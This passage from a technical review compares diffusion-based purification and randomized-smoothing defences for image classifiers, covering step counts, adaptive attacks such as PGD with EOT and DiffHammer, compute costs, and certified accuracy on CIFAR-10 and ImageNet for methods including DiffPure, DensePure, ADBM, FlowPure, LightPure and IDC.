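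As the last column shows, an attacker who ignores the randomness in denoising and computes gradients through DDIM does only about 2 points worse against a DDPM defence than one who simulates the randomness faithfully. Random denoising therefore may not force attackers to use much more compute.

### What remains of the case for 100 steps

On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, 100 random steps give 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy, while one deterministic step gives 91.80% and 41.41%. The 100 steps take about 74 times as long. If these accuracies held for all inputs, the 100 steps would label more inputs correctly than the single step only if more than about 23% of inputs were attacked at this strength.

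A defender who wants the extra robustness can get it with less computation by adding more noise. In Li and colleagues' tests of different noise levels, five deterministic steps gave 91.01% clean and 44.53% robust accuracy at 120 forward steps, and 89.84% and 47.85% at 130. The 100-step random purifier falls between these two settings on both measures, so five steps with slightly more noise give roughly the same trade-off with a twentieth of the network evaluations. This comparison comes from one group and samples of 512 images. If the gap between the samplers is wider, as other studies found, the deterministic sampler would need more noise to match the random one's robustness and would lose more clean accuracy.

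Lee and Kim provide the main evidence against using fewer steps. They found that more denoising steps can improve robustness, and that DDPM gains more from them than DDIM does. But they generated many of their attacks through only five steps, so the attacker's copy of the defence became less accurate as the defence used more steps. Some of the improvement may come from that mismatch, although they saw the same tendency when attacker and defender used the same number of steps, up to 20.

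A better argument for random denoising is that it adds a second layer of secret noise, but that doesn't require 100 steps either. By Lee and Kim's formula, even a two-step DDPM purifier adds fresh noise once during denoising.

### Large photographs

There is much less evidence for ImageNet-sized images. Lee and Kim varied the number of denoising steps on ImageNet, with 200 forward steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, and describe the results as similar to those on CIFAR-10. They tested only DDPM, with the shortened attack they used for all their ImageNet tests.

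The most recent large-image result, from January 2026, is *NADD*, which uses 29 steps per image. It is about 3.8 times as fast as 100-step DiffPure on the same card. Almost all of this speed-up comes from taking fewer steps, since the paper measured similar times per step, 0.037 seconds for NADD and 0.041 for DiffPure. The abstract reports a 47-times speed-up over Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier, but the paper's table lists 46.98 seconds for that purifier and 1.08 for NADD, a ratio of 43.5.

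*NADD* doesn't establish how few steps a large image needs, because it also changes the diffusion model, the amount of noise and the denoising path. It is another example of a random purifier that works with far fewer than 100 steps, since it adds noise while denoising. Its much higher starting noise may explain why it needs as many as 29 steps, because a single estimate of the clean image from that noise level would be mostly blur. At DiffPure's noise level, the first estimate is already good enough to classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a more accurate solver can improve little.

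Li and colleagues used five deterministic steps on their 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 150 forward steps and images 224 pixels wide. Clean accuracy was 77.3%, and robust accuracy under PGD with EOT at the 4/255 limit was 22.2%. Lee and Kim reported a higher robust accuracy of 38.71% for DiffPure with random denoising on the full 1,000 classes, and Kang and colleagues reported 28.13%, although a task with fewer classes should be easier. The stronger attack used by Li and colleagues may account for the whole difference. Deterministic denoising may also reduce robustness more on large photographs than on CIFAR-10, but none of these studies compares the two samplers on large images under the same attack.

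## One-shot denoising for certified robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a stated size would alter the answer. It is a lower bound on true robustness, while robust accuracy is an upper bound. For large networks, the guarantee usually comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image. One-shot denoising suits this method well because a purifier that needs 100 evaluations per copy is hard to run on that many copies.

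### From votes to a guaranteed radius

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose label A would win a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other label would win more than p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

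R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share to standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Length is measured in l2 (Euclidean) distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter 100 pixel values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 by about 8.

The tester can't run every possible noisy copy, so p_A has to be estimated. The tester first runs 100 copies to pick the likely winning label, then runs a much larger batch to find a lower limit on that label's share that holds with 99.9% confidence. This limit is used as p_A. In the worst case, all the remaining probability goes to one other label, so the tester sets p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

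For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 copies "cat". The lower limit on the share is about 89%, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, and the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or 0.61. If it labeled 90 of only 100 copies "cat", the lower limit would be much looser and the radius would be below 0.4.

The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give "cat" a share of 89% on the original image, which is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has length d, this classifier's share for "cat" falls to Φ(1.23 − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. A change of length 0.4 lowers the share to 67%, so "cat" keeps its majority, and a change of length 0.61 lowers it to 50%. Any real classifier that starts with the same 89% share does at least as well.

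A certificate needs no adaptive attack to confirm it, because the proof already covers an attacker who knows every weight and computes perfect gradients. The theorem assumes nothing about the network that labels the noisy copies, and that network may itself be random, so it can include a purifier. Testing computes no gradients, so it avoids the gradient errors that inflated DiffPure's early scores.

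The guarantee has limits. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with exact guarantees, calls too high for security-critical uses. The guarantee also depends on the noise staying unpredictable. An attacker just inside the radius can push the winning share close to 50%, so a system using few copies often returns no answer.

### One diffusion evaluation before the classifier

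Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) kept the ordinary classifier and put a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, without training any models themselves.

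The one adjustment they needed was to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, while a diffusion model expects an image shrunk by √α with noise of standard deviation √(1 − α). Multiplying the noisy copy by √α makes the two agree if

σ² = (1 − α) / α

The diffusion model's pixels run from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale becomes 0.5, which gives α = 0.8. The system looks up the time at which the model's schedule reaches that α, estimates the clean image in one evaluation, and classifies it. On DiffPure's schedule, that time would be about 0.145. A σ of 0.25, or 64 levels out of 255, is the weakest smoothing noise in common use, and it is about 50% stronger than the 43 levels DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10.

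On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) with an undefended accuracy of 97.9%. They used 100,000 copies per image.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% | 65.8% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 32.1% |

On ImageNet, they used a larger transformer with an undefended accuracy of 88.6%, and 10,000 copies per image.

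| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 57%, and *Denoised Smoothing* had reached 33%. Part of the improvement comes from stronger classifiers trained on extra data, but the diffusion model also removed noise better than a denoiser trained specifically for the task. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

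### Paying for radius with clean accuracy

For a given vote share, the certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise also lowers the vote share by hiding evidence that the classifier needs. As σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0, the clean-accuracy loss grows from 9.8 points to 20.9 and then 48.4 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.8 points to 11.5 and then 28.6 on ImageNet. The smaller ImageNet losses fit Cohen and colleagues' earlier observation that larger images can withstand more noise per pixel.

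The zeros in the tables come instead from a limit on the radius the test can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the tester can only be confident that p_A is above 99.93%, which caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Using 100,000 copies raises the cap only to 3.8σ, so a tester who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise.

Papers usually report certified accuracy with the best σ for each radius, so a single row of results mixes several systems. A defender has to choose one σ for all radii. On ImageNet, choosing σ = 1.0 to get some guarantees at radius 2.0 means giving up 21 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

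Choosing σ separately for each image might avoid this. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the neighbourhood of the image. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ, certify that choice as well, and take the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, with a fine-tuned classifier, the system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 0%. The adaptive system can therefore certify images at radius 2.0, but it loses about 4 points at the smaller radii and takes 60% longer to certify.

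"Clean accuracy" in these tables is also stricter than elsewhere. An image counts as correct only if the tester can show that the right label wins on more than half of all noisy copies. For one-shot denoising on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measured 62.0% by this strict standard and 69.6% by ordinary clean accuracy. Some of the reported loss therefore comes from correct predictions that the tester couldn't prove.

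### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues argued for denoising once because it takes less computation and gives better accuracy, since the fresh noise in random denoising can only destroy information about the original. In their examples at σ = 1.0, a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. The full random process gave sharp pictures with invented details, and some showed a different object, so denoising had in effect settled part of the classification incorrectly.

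This argument applies to random denoising, but a deterministic sampler with 35 evaluations per image beat one-shot denoising on CIFAR-10 at every noise level tested.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | One-shot | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Deterministic, 35 evaluations | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One-shot | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
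| Vision transformer | Deterministic, 35 evaluations | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The gain in clean accuracy is small at low noise and up to 18 points at high noise, where a one-shot estimate is very blurry. The gain is also much larger for the Wide ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10 images, so blur probably affects the transformer less. *Consistency Purification* (2024) also aims for sharp images, using a network trained to denoise in one step.

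*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random sampler and uses voting to handle its errors. For each noisy copy, it runs ten random reverse steps, repeats this 40 times and takes the majority label, which counts as one vote in the smoothing.

The inner vote matters because the certified radius grows with the size of the majority in the outer vote. If each random denoising run has a 70% chance of giving the right label for every noisy copy, the radius is 0.52σ with one run per copy and more than 2.3σ with 40. Xiao and colleagues found that more steps lowered certified accuracy when there was no inner vote, as expected from the argument for one-shot denoising.

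The paper compares its method with its own rerun of one-shot denoising, using 500 images per dataset. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy from 59.8% to 67.0% at radius 1.0 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 64.6% at radius 0.5, while clean accuracy at the same noise level fell from 88.0% to 87.6%.

The CIFAR-10 gain depends on the baseline. Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% at that radius on the whole test set, only 1.6 points below DensePure. However, Sun, Mao and Vechev also reran the one-shot method and got 57.0%, so the lower baseline may be the fairer one. On ImageNet, by contrast, the rerun at radius 1.0 scored 5.5 points above the original figure.

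Shpilevskiy and colleagues found less benefit in an independent test on 250 ImageNet images with five votes per copy. At radius zero and σ = 1.0, DensePure certified 61.6% of images and one-shot denoising 62.0%. At σ = 2.0, DensePure certified 31.2% and one-shot denoising 26.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Going from one vote to five never raised ordinary clean accuracy. When most runs misclassify an image, voting only makes the wrong label more certain.

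Their own system starts from pure noise and steers the denoising towards the input, much as GDMP does. Unlike GDMP, it stops steering once it has revealed as much about the input as one noisy copy would, which keeps the certificate valid. A version that finishes with a one-shot estimate had the highest clean accuracy at all three noise levels, though at σ = 1.0 it led one-shot denoising by only 0.4 points.

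### The whole bill

One-shot smoothing takes one denoiser evaluation and one classifier pass per noisy copy of the image. On an A100, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second in large batches. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level takes two weeks.

The reported latency for ImageNet is 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. Given the model's size, this is probably the time for the whole batch, in which case 10,000 noisy copies take about eight minutes. If it is the time for each copy, they take more than four hours.

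Predicting a label without certifying it takes far less computation, because finding the winner of a vote takes fewer copies than measuring its margin. With a ResNet-50 and no denoiser, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies and 0.15 seconds to predict its label with 100. With fewer copies, the system more often returns no label, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

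Predicting from 100 noisy copies of an image takes as many denoiser evaluations as DiffPure, but the evaluations can run in parallel. At 825 copies per second, 100 copies of a CIFAR-10 image take 0.12 seconds. Li and colleagues reported 4.4 seconds for DiffPure, using a slower GPU and a different network.

DensePure multiplies the number of evaluations by 400. Certifying one ImageNet image takes 4 million evaluations, and certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies takes 40 million. A prediction with 100 copies takes 40,000. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and suggest a lighter version with two steps and ten votes, which still needs 20 evaluations per copy.

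Certification can also take more computation than an attack. The PGD test that Li and colleagues recommend takes 4,000 forward evaluations against a one-step purifier, while a certificate that uses 100,000 noisy copies takes 25 times as many.

Recent attempts to reduce this computation weaken or replace the usual certificate. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares and uses a calibration step to turn its predictions into conservative radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers substitute certificates that require less computation, but their guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. Such a guarantee protects less against an attacker, who can look for inputs on which the certificate is wrong.

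### The strongest results

The largest recent gains with a single denoising step come from training the classifier on denoised images. Carlini and colleagues had already tried this on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. It raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2%, recovering about a third of the clean-accuracy loss. For the Wide ResNet, it recovered about a fifth. These shares roughly measure how much of the loss arose because denoised images differ from the classifier's original training images.

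In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier only on denoised images it still recognised, reasoning that an image that has lost its object teaches a false label. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the original one-shot method.

The one-shot output equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the network's noise estimate, so the same error distorts the image more at higher noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjust the noise draw for each training image to increase the classifier's error, then train on the resulting harder images.

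The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

| Method | Evaluations per copy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, no training (Carlini and colleagues) | 1 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
| DensePure (Xiao and colleagues) | 400 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 500 |
| One-shot, ordinary fine-tuning (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% | 100 |
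| One-shot, fine-tuning on harder noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

The margin of error with 100 images is up to 10 points, so the last row doesn't establish that harder noise beats ordinary fine-tuning. It does suggest that a fine-tuned classifier gets close to DensePure with 1/400 as many denoiser evaluations. Clean accuracy for the last row was 79% at radii up to 1.5 and 68% at larger radii.

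On CIFAR-10, the same training gave 75.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. The fine-tuned transformer of Carlini and colleagues has higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (65.5%) but much lower certified accuracy at radius 1.0 (35.5%).

These radii are small compared with the attacks used on DiffPure. A certificate against every change within the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 needs a radius of at least 1.74. At radius 1.75, Sun, Mao and Vechev certified 7.3% of images with one-shot denoising at σ = 1.0, and 8.8% with their adaptive system. Both figures are well below DiffPure's 45.83% accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack, so these certificates don't guarantee accuracy near that level. On ImageNet, the 4/255 limit requires a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

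## Networks trained to purify in one pass

One-shot denoising with an ordinary diffusion model produces blurred output when the noise is strong, and the model has not been trained to remove attacks. Consistency models address the blur, and other methods train the network on attacked images.

### Consistency models

Deterministic denoising moves an image along a smooth path from noise to a clean picture. A consistency model is a network D that jumps from any point on such a path straight to its clean end. Its training condition is

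D(x_t, t) = D(x_s, s)

for any two points x_t and x_s on the same path. At the clean end, D must also return its input unchanged. Without this second requirement, a network could meet the first by turning every input into the same grey square.

The usual training method, distillation, uses an existing diffusion model to supply the paths. The diffusion model takes one small step from a noisy image to a slightly cleaner one, and training penalises any difference between the consistency model's outputs for the two images.

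In the two-class example of cats and dogs, a perfect consistency model would return +1 where one-shot denoising gave 0.38. It has no more information about the original than the one-shot denoiser does, so the gain comes only from giving the classifier a value like those in its training data.

*Consistency Purification* uses such a network for randomized smoothing, with one evaluation for each noisy copy of the image. A consistency model learns to produce realistic pictures, but they may show the wrong object. The method therefore fine-tunes the network by adding noise to clean images and penalising the LPIPS distance between each output and its original. LPIPS compares the internal activations of a pretrained image-recognition network instead of raw pixels.

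Fine-tuning with a squared pixel error penalty left certified accuracy at radius 0.5 unchanged at 59.8%, while an LPIPS penalty raised it to 62.4%. Squared error favors averaged outputs, so it pushes the network back towards the blur it was meant to avoid.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. The consistency model was distilled from EDM, the newer diffusion model.

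| Purifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, DDPM network | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| One-shot, EDM network | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 40.8% | 32.4% |
| Many deterministic steps, EDM network | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 42.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

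The fine-tuned model beats one-shot denoising with the DDPM network by an average of 5.1 points. About 2.0 of those points come from switching to the EDM network, 1.6 from the consistency model and 1.6 from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the consistency model did about as well as the multi-step sampler it imitates, which is the goal of distillation. The test used 500 images, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 4 points, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more reliable.

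On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, the differences at small radii were larger.

| Purifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.15 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, DDPM network | 53.0% | 32.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Consistency model | 61.0% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 69.0% | 35.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |

These figures come from only 100 images, and the 16-point gain at radius 0 is the only one clearly too large to be chance. The comparison had no EDM baseline, so some of that gain may again come from a better diffusion model. The radii are also tiny. A change of length 0.35, spread evenly over the 12,288 pixel values of such an image, shifts each value by less than one level out of 255.

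The CIFAR-10 experiments started from a public consistency model. ImageNet-64 had no suitable one, so the group trained its own for 120,000 steps. No public consistency model existed for 256×256-pixel photographs, and training one was too expensive. *DBLP* (2025) applies a related form of consistency distillation to compressed images instead of pixels.

### ADBM learns to subtract the attack

Li and colleagues changed what the denoiser learns to predict. Suppose an attacker adds δ to a clean image x, and the purifier adds noise ε at a noise level with signal share α. The one-shot estimate of the clean image is then

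x̂₀ = x + δ + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε_θ)

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. A network that identified the noise perfectly would make the last term zero and leave the whole attack in the image. Ordinary purification can remove part of δ only because the network cannot fully separate the attack from the noise.

ADBM trains the network to predict this instead:

ε + √(α/(1 − α)) · δ

At t* = 0.1, the multiplier on δ is about 2.9. If the network predicts this target exactly, the δ terms cancel and x̂₀ equals x. For samplers with several steps, the training images at lower noise levels contain less of the attack. Halfway back from t* = 0.1, about 26% of the attack remains, and at zero noise none does.

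Training requires attacks, so for each batch Li and colleagues ran three PGD steps to find changes that would fool a fixed classifier after one-shot purification. They kept the same noise and noise level throughout each search, so they didn't have to average over many random runs. At the 8/255 limit, five-step robust accuracy was 47.7% for the full method, 44.0% when the changes were generated without the classifier, and 42.2% for DiffPure. Most of the gain over DiffPure therefore came from aiming the attacks at a classifier.

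Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the diffusion model's original training. Each step also includes three gradient calculations for the attack, so fine-tuning probably took closer to a third of the original training's computation.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under full-gradient PGD with EOT, with the same perturbation limits as the earlier DiffPure tests (8/255 for l-infinity, 12 for l1 and 1 for l2). The undefended accuracy is 97.02%.

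| Purifier | Reverse steps | Clean | Robust, l-infinity | Robust, l1 | Robust, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 92.3% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| ADBM | 1 | 91.5% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 61.9% |
| ADBM | 2 | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 63.2% |
| ADBM | 5 | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

With one step, ADBM gains 2.7 points of l-infinity robustness and loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy. The robustness gain is not much larger than the test's standard deviation of about 2 points. The five-step gain over DiffPure is more convincing, at 5.5 points, and on SVHN it was 8.2 points.

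Five-step DiffPure can match ADBM's l-infinity robustness if the defender raises the noise to 130 forward steps, but its clean accuracy is then about 2 points lower than ADBM's. On CIFAR-10, ADBM's fine-tuning therefore mainly preserves clean accuracy that would be lost to the extra noise.

### What the one-step error bound assumes

Li and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between ADBM's one-step output and the clean image is at most

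T · (1 − α)/α · L

where T is the number of noise levels and L is an upper limit on the training loss. If L were zero, a single step would remove the attack perfectly. DiffPure's bound offers no such possibility.

The theorem assumes the loss is small for the particular attacked image being purified. Training only lowers the average loss over training images and three-step attacks, while an adaptive attacker searches for changes the network handles badly. Noise also hides details of the original, so the loss cannot reach zero on real photographs even without an attacker.

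With T = 100, the factor in front of L is about 11.6, and the bound guarantees that purification brings a fully attacked CIFAR-10 image closer to the original only if L is below about 1.04. The noise has an expected squared length of 3,072, so the network would have to account for all but 0.03% of it. No practical denoiser is likely to come close, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

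### A retest with the opposite ranking

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) retrained ADBM with its published settings and attacked it with DiffHammer, an adaptive attack that concentrates on the purification runs easiest to exploit. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, ADBM kept 32.35% accuracy and DiffPure 40.64%. On CIFAR-100, ADBM kept 7.13% and DiffPure 15.87%.

The retest did not compare the two purifiers on equal terms. DiffPure used ten random denoising steps while the attacker simulated five, so the attacker's gradients were approximate. ADBM used five deterministic steps, all of which the attacker simulated. Random denoising had also given DiffPure an advantage of 5 to 10 points in most earlier comparisons, enough to account for the gap on CIFAR-10. The retest therefore doesn't show that ADBM's training made it weaker, but no independent test has yet confirmed ADBM's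 advantage over DiffPure.

DiffHammer also shows how much a random defence depends on limiting retries. When an attack counted as successful if the same image fooled the system at least once in ten submissions, accuracy fell to 17.70% for DiffPure and 13.15% for ADBM.

### Flow matching from attacked images to clean ones

Diffusion training always starts from Gaussian noise. Flow matching can connect any two sets of images, so a purifier can learn to go directly from attacked images to clean ones without adding noise. For an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁, the training draws a straight line between them:

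x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The network takes a point x_t on the line from x₀ to x₁ and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To purify an image, the system repeatedly moves it a short way in the predicted direction. If the predictions were perfect, one step would be enough. FlowPure takes ten steps, but this section includes it because of how it is trained.

Collaert and colleagues trained one version on PGD attacks of varying strength against a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. With this version, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.00%, slightly above the 95.81% of the undefended classifier. The training included attacks close to zero strength, so the network learned to change clean images very little. Under a transferred PGD attack at 8/255, accuracy was 92.23%, about 3 points above DiffPure's.

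FlowPure's accuracy fell to 1.17% under the DiffHammer attack. The purifier adds no noise and always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker who knows the network can compute a reliable gradient through it. Chen and Lu's MAEP also adds no noise, but it was tested only against transferred attacks. FlowPure's result is a reason to doubt that MAEP, despite its high clean accuracy, would withstand an attacker who knows the purifier.

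Even BPDA, which was weak against DiffPure, reduced the PGD-trained version's accuracy to 13.34%. When computing gradients, BPDA usually treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation works well against simple filters, which barely alter clean images, and poorly against diffusion purifiers, which alter them a lot. A purifier that preserves clean images almost perfectly is therefore easier to attack with this approximation.

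A second version of FlowPure is trained only on clean images and Gaussian noise. It adds noise to the input, then denoises it in ten steps with fresh noise at each step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its noise relative to the image is about 45 levels, close to DiffPure's 43. It reaches 89.60% clean accuracy and 43.12% accuracy under DiffHammer, close to DiffPure's 89.99% and 40.64%.

At lower noise, the flow model did better than DiffPure. With clean accuracy near 91%, it kept 40.42% accuracy under the DiffHammer attack, compared with 35.25% for DiffPure. The attacker again simulated five of the ten steps in both cases, which may have weakened the attack on one model more than on the other.

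*FMVP* (2026) extends flow matching to video. During training, it replaces random parts of each attacked clip with Gaussian noise and teaches the network to recover the clean clip. This masking hides part of the attack and restores some of the randomness that FlowPure's attack-trained version lacks.

### LightPure, a purifier for mobile devices

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) replaces the diffusion model with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that distinguishes them from real ones.

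A generator trained to undo a single round of noise tended to copy its input, including any attack, and robustness dropped by more than 50%. LightPure therefore adds noise twice during training. The generator estimates a clean image from the noisier one. LightPure then adds noise to that estimate, and the discriminator compares the result with the less noisy image from the first round. A penalty for low structural similarity between these two images helps preserve the picture.

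LightPure adds noise once and runs its generator once to purify an image. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the published settings give noise of about 23 levels, roughly half of DiffPure's. The lower noise probably helps keep clean accuracy high. On CIFAR-10, LightPure lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points from an undefended 94.37%. On a set of German traffic signs, Khalili and colleagues report almost no loss from 97.26%, but elsewhere they give LightPure's accuracy as around 96%.

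The LightPure paper tested robustness with the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, using full gradients and 20 EOT runs. Accuracy averaged above 80% across datasets when the attacker knew the purifier but computed the attack on a different classifier. That attacker is weaker than the one in the ADBM tests. AutoAttack was also much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so LightPure's robustness to PGD with EOT remains uncertain.

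On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, LightPure took about 200 milliseconds per image, around a tenth of the time DiffPure took with 10 to 30 steps. DiffPure's network had 36 million parameters, fewer than the 46 million in LightPure's GAN generator, so one deterministic DiffPure step might be about as fast as LightPure. If so, LightPure's advantage over one-step DiffPure would have to come from better accuracy.

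### IDC, a diffusion model that classifies

Mei and colleagues trained a diffusion model, IDC, to turn each photograph into a fixed pattern that represents its class, rather than to purify the photograph. The patterns are random images made orthogonal to one another, which keeps them far apart. The system runs four denoising steps and chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the output.

Because the output no longer has to look like a photograph, the network can be small. Pruning reduced it from 237 million parameters to 9.4 million. One CIFAR-10 prediction takes 27.09 billion arithmetic operations, about 1/526 of DiffPure's 14.26 trillion. Most of that gap comes from DiffPure's 100 steps. If the denoiser accounts for nearly all of DiffPure's operations, a one-step version would need about 0.14 trillion, still about five times as many as IDC.

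IDC's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.9%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18. At the 8/255 limit, its robust accuracy is 84.8% under 20-step PGD and 84.7% under PGD with EOT, but 59.9% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is the relevant one because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

The high PGD scores probably reflect gradients that mislead the attacker. When Mei and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 20/255, IDC's accuracy under PGD stayed relatively stable, at around 70% or more. The larger limit should give a working attack many more ways to succeed. AutoAttack includes a method that needs no gradients, which may be how it found weaknesses that PGD missed. An attack designed around IDC's label patterns could lower the score further.

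The CIFAR-10 result also does not carry over to harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, IDC's accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.7%, compared with 24.0% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

### Does specialised training give up generality?

An off-the-shelf diffusion model is tied to no particular classifier or attack. The methods above keep different amounts of that freedom.

| Method | Training | Attacked images in training | Classifier in training | Evaluations per image or noisy copy |
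|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency model | Distillation and fine-tuning | No | Not the defended one | 1 |
| ADBM | 30,000 fine-tuning steps | Yes | Yes | 1 to 5 |
| FlowPure, attack-trained | 300,000 steps | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 300,000 steps | No | No | 10 |
| LightPure | New GAN for each dataset | No | No | 1 |
| IDC | 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set | No | Replaces it | 4 |

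Training with one classifier can make a purifier less useful for others. *Consistency Purification* compares its fine-tuned consistency model with Diffusion Calibration, an earlier method that fine-tunes a diffusion model using a WideResNet-28-10. At radius 0.5, the two methods scored 59.8% and 59.2% respectively with that classifier, but Diffusion Calibration was about 5 points behind with a vision transformer and with a ResNet-56.

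ADBM transferred better. Li and colleagues used the version trained against a WideResNet-70-16 to purify inputs for two other classifiers, and averaged robust accuracy over the three kinds of PGD attack in the earlier table.

| New classifier | DiffPure | ADBM trained on the old classifier | ADBM trained on the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.8% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Vision transformer | 39.5% | 43.2% | 45.1% |

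The transferred purifier kept almost all of the gain over DiffPure with the closely related WideResNet, and about two thirds of it with the transformer. Defenders who change classifiers can therefore keep using ADBM and retrain it only if they need the last few points of accuracy.

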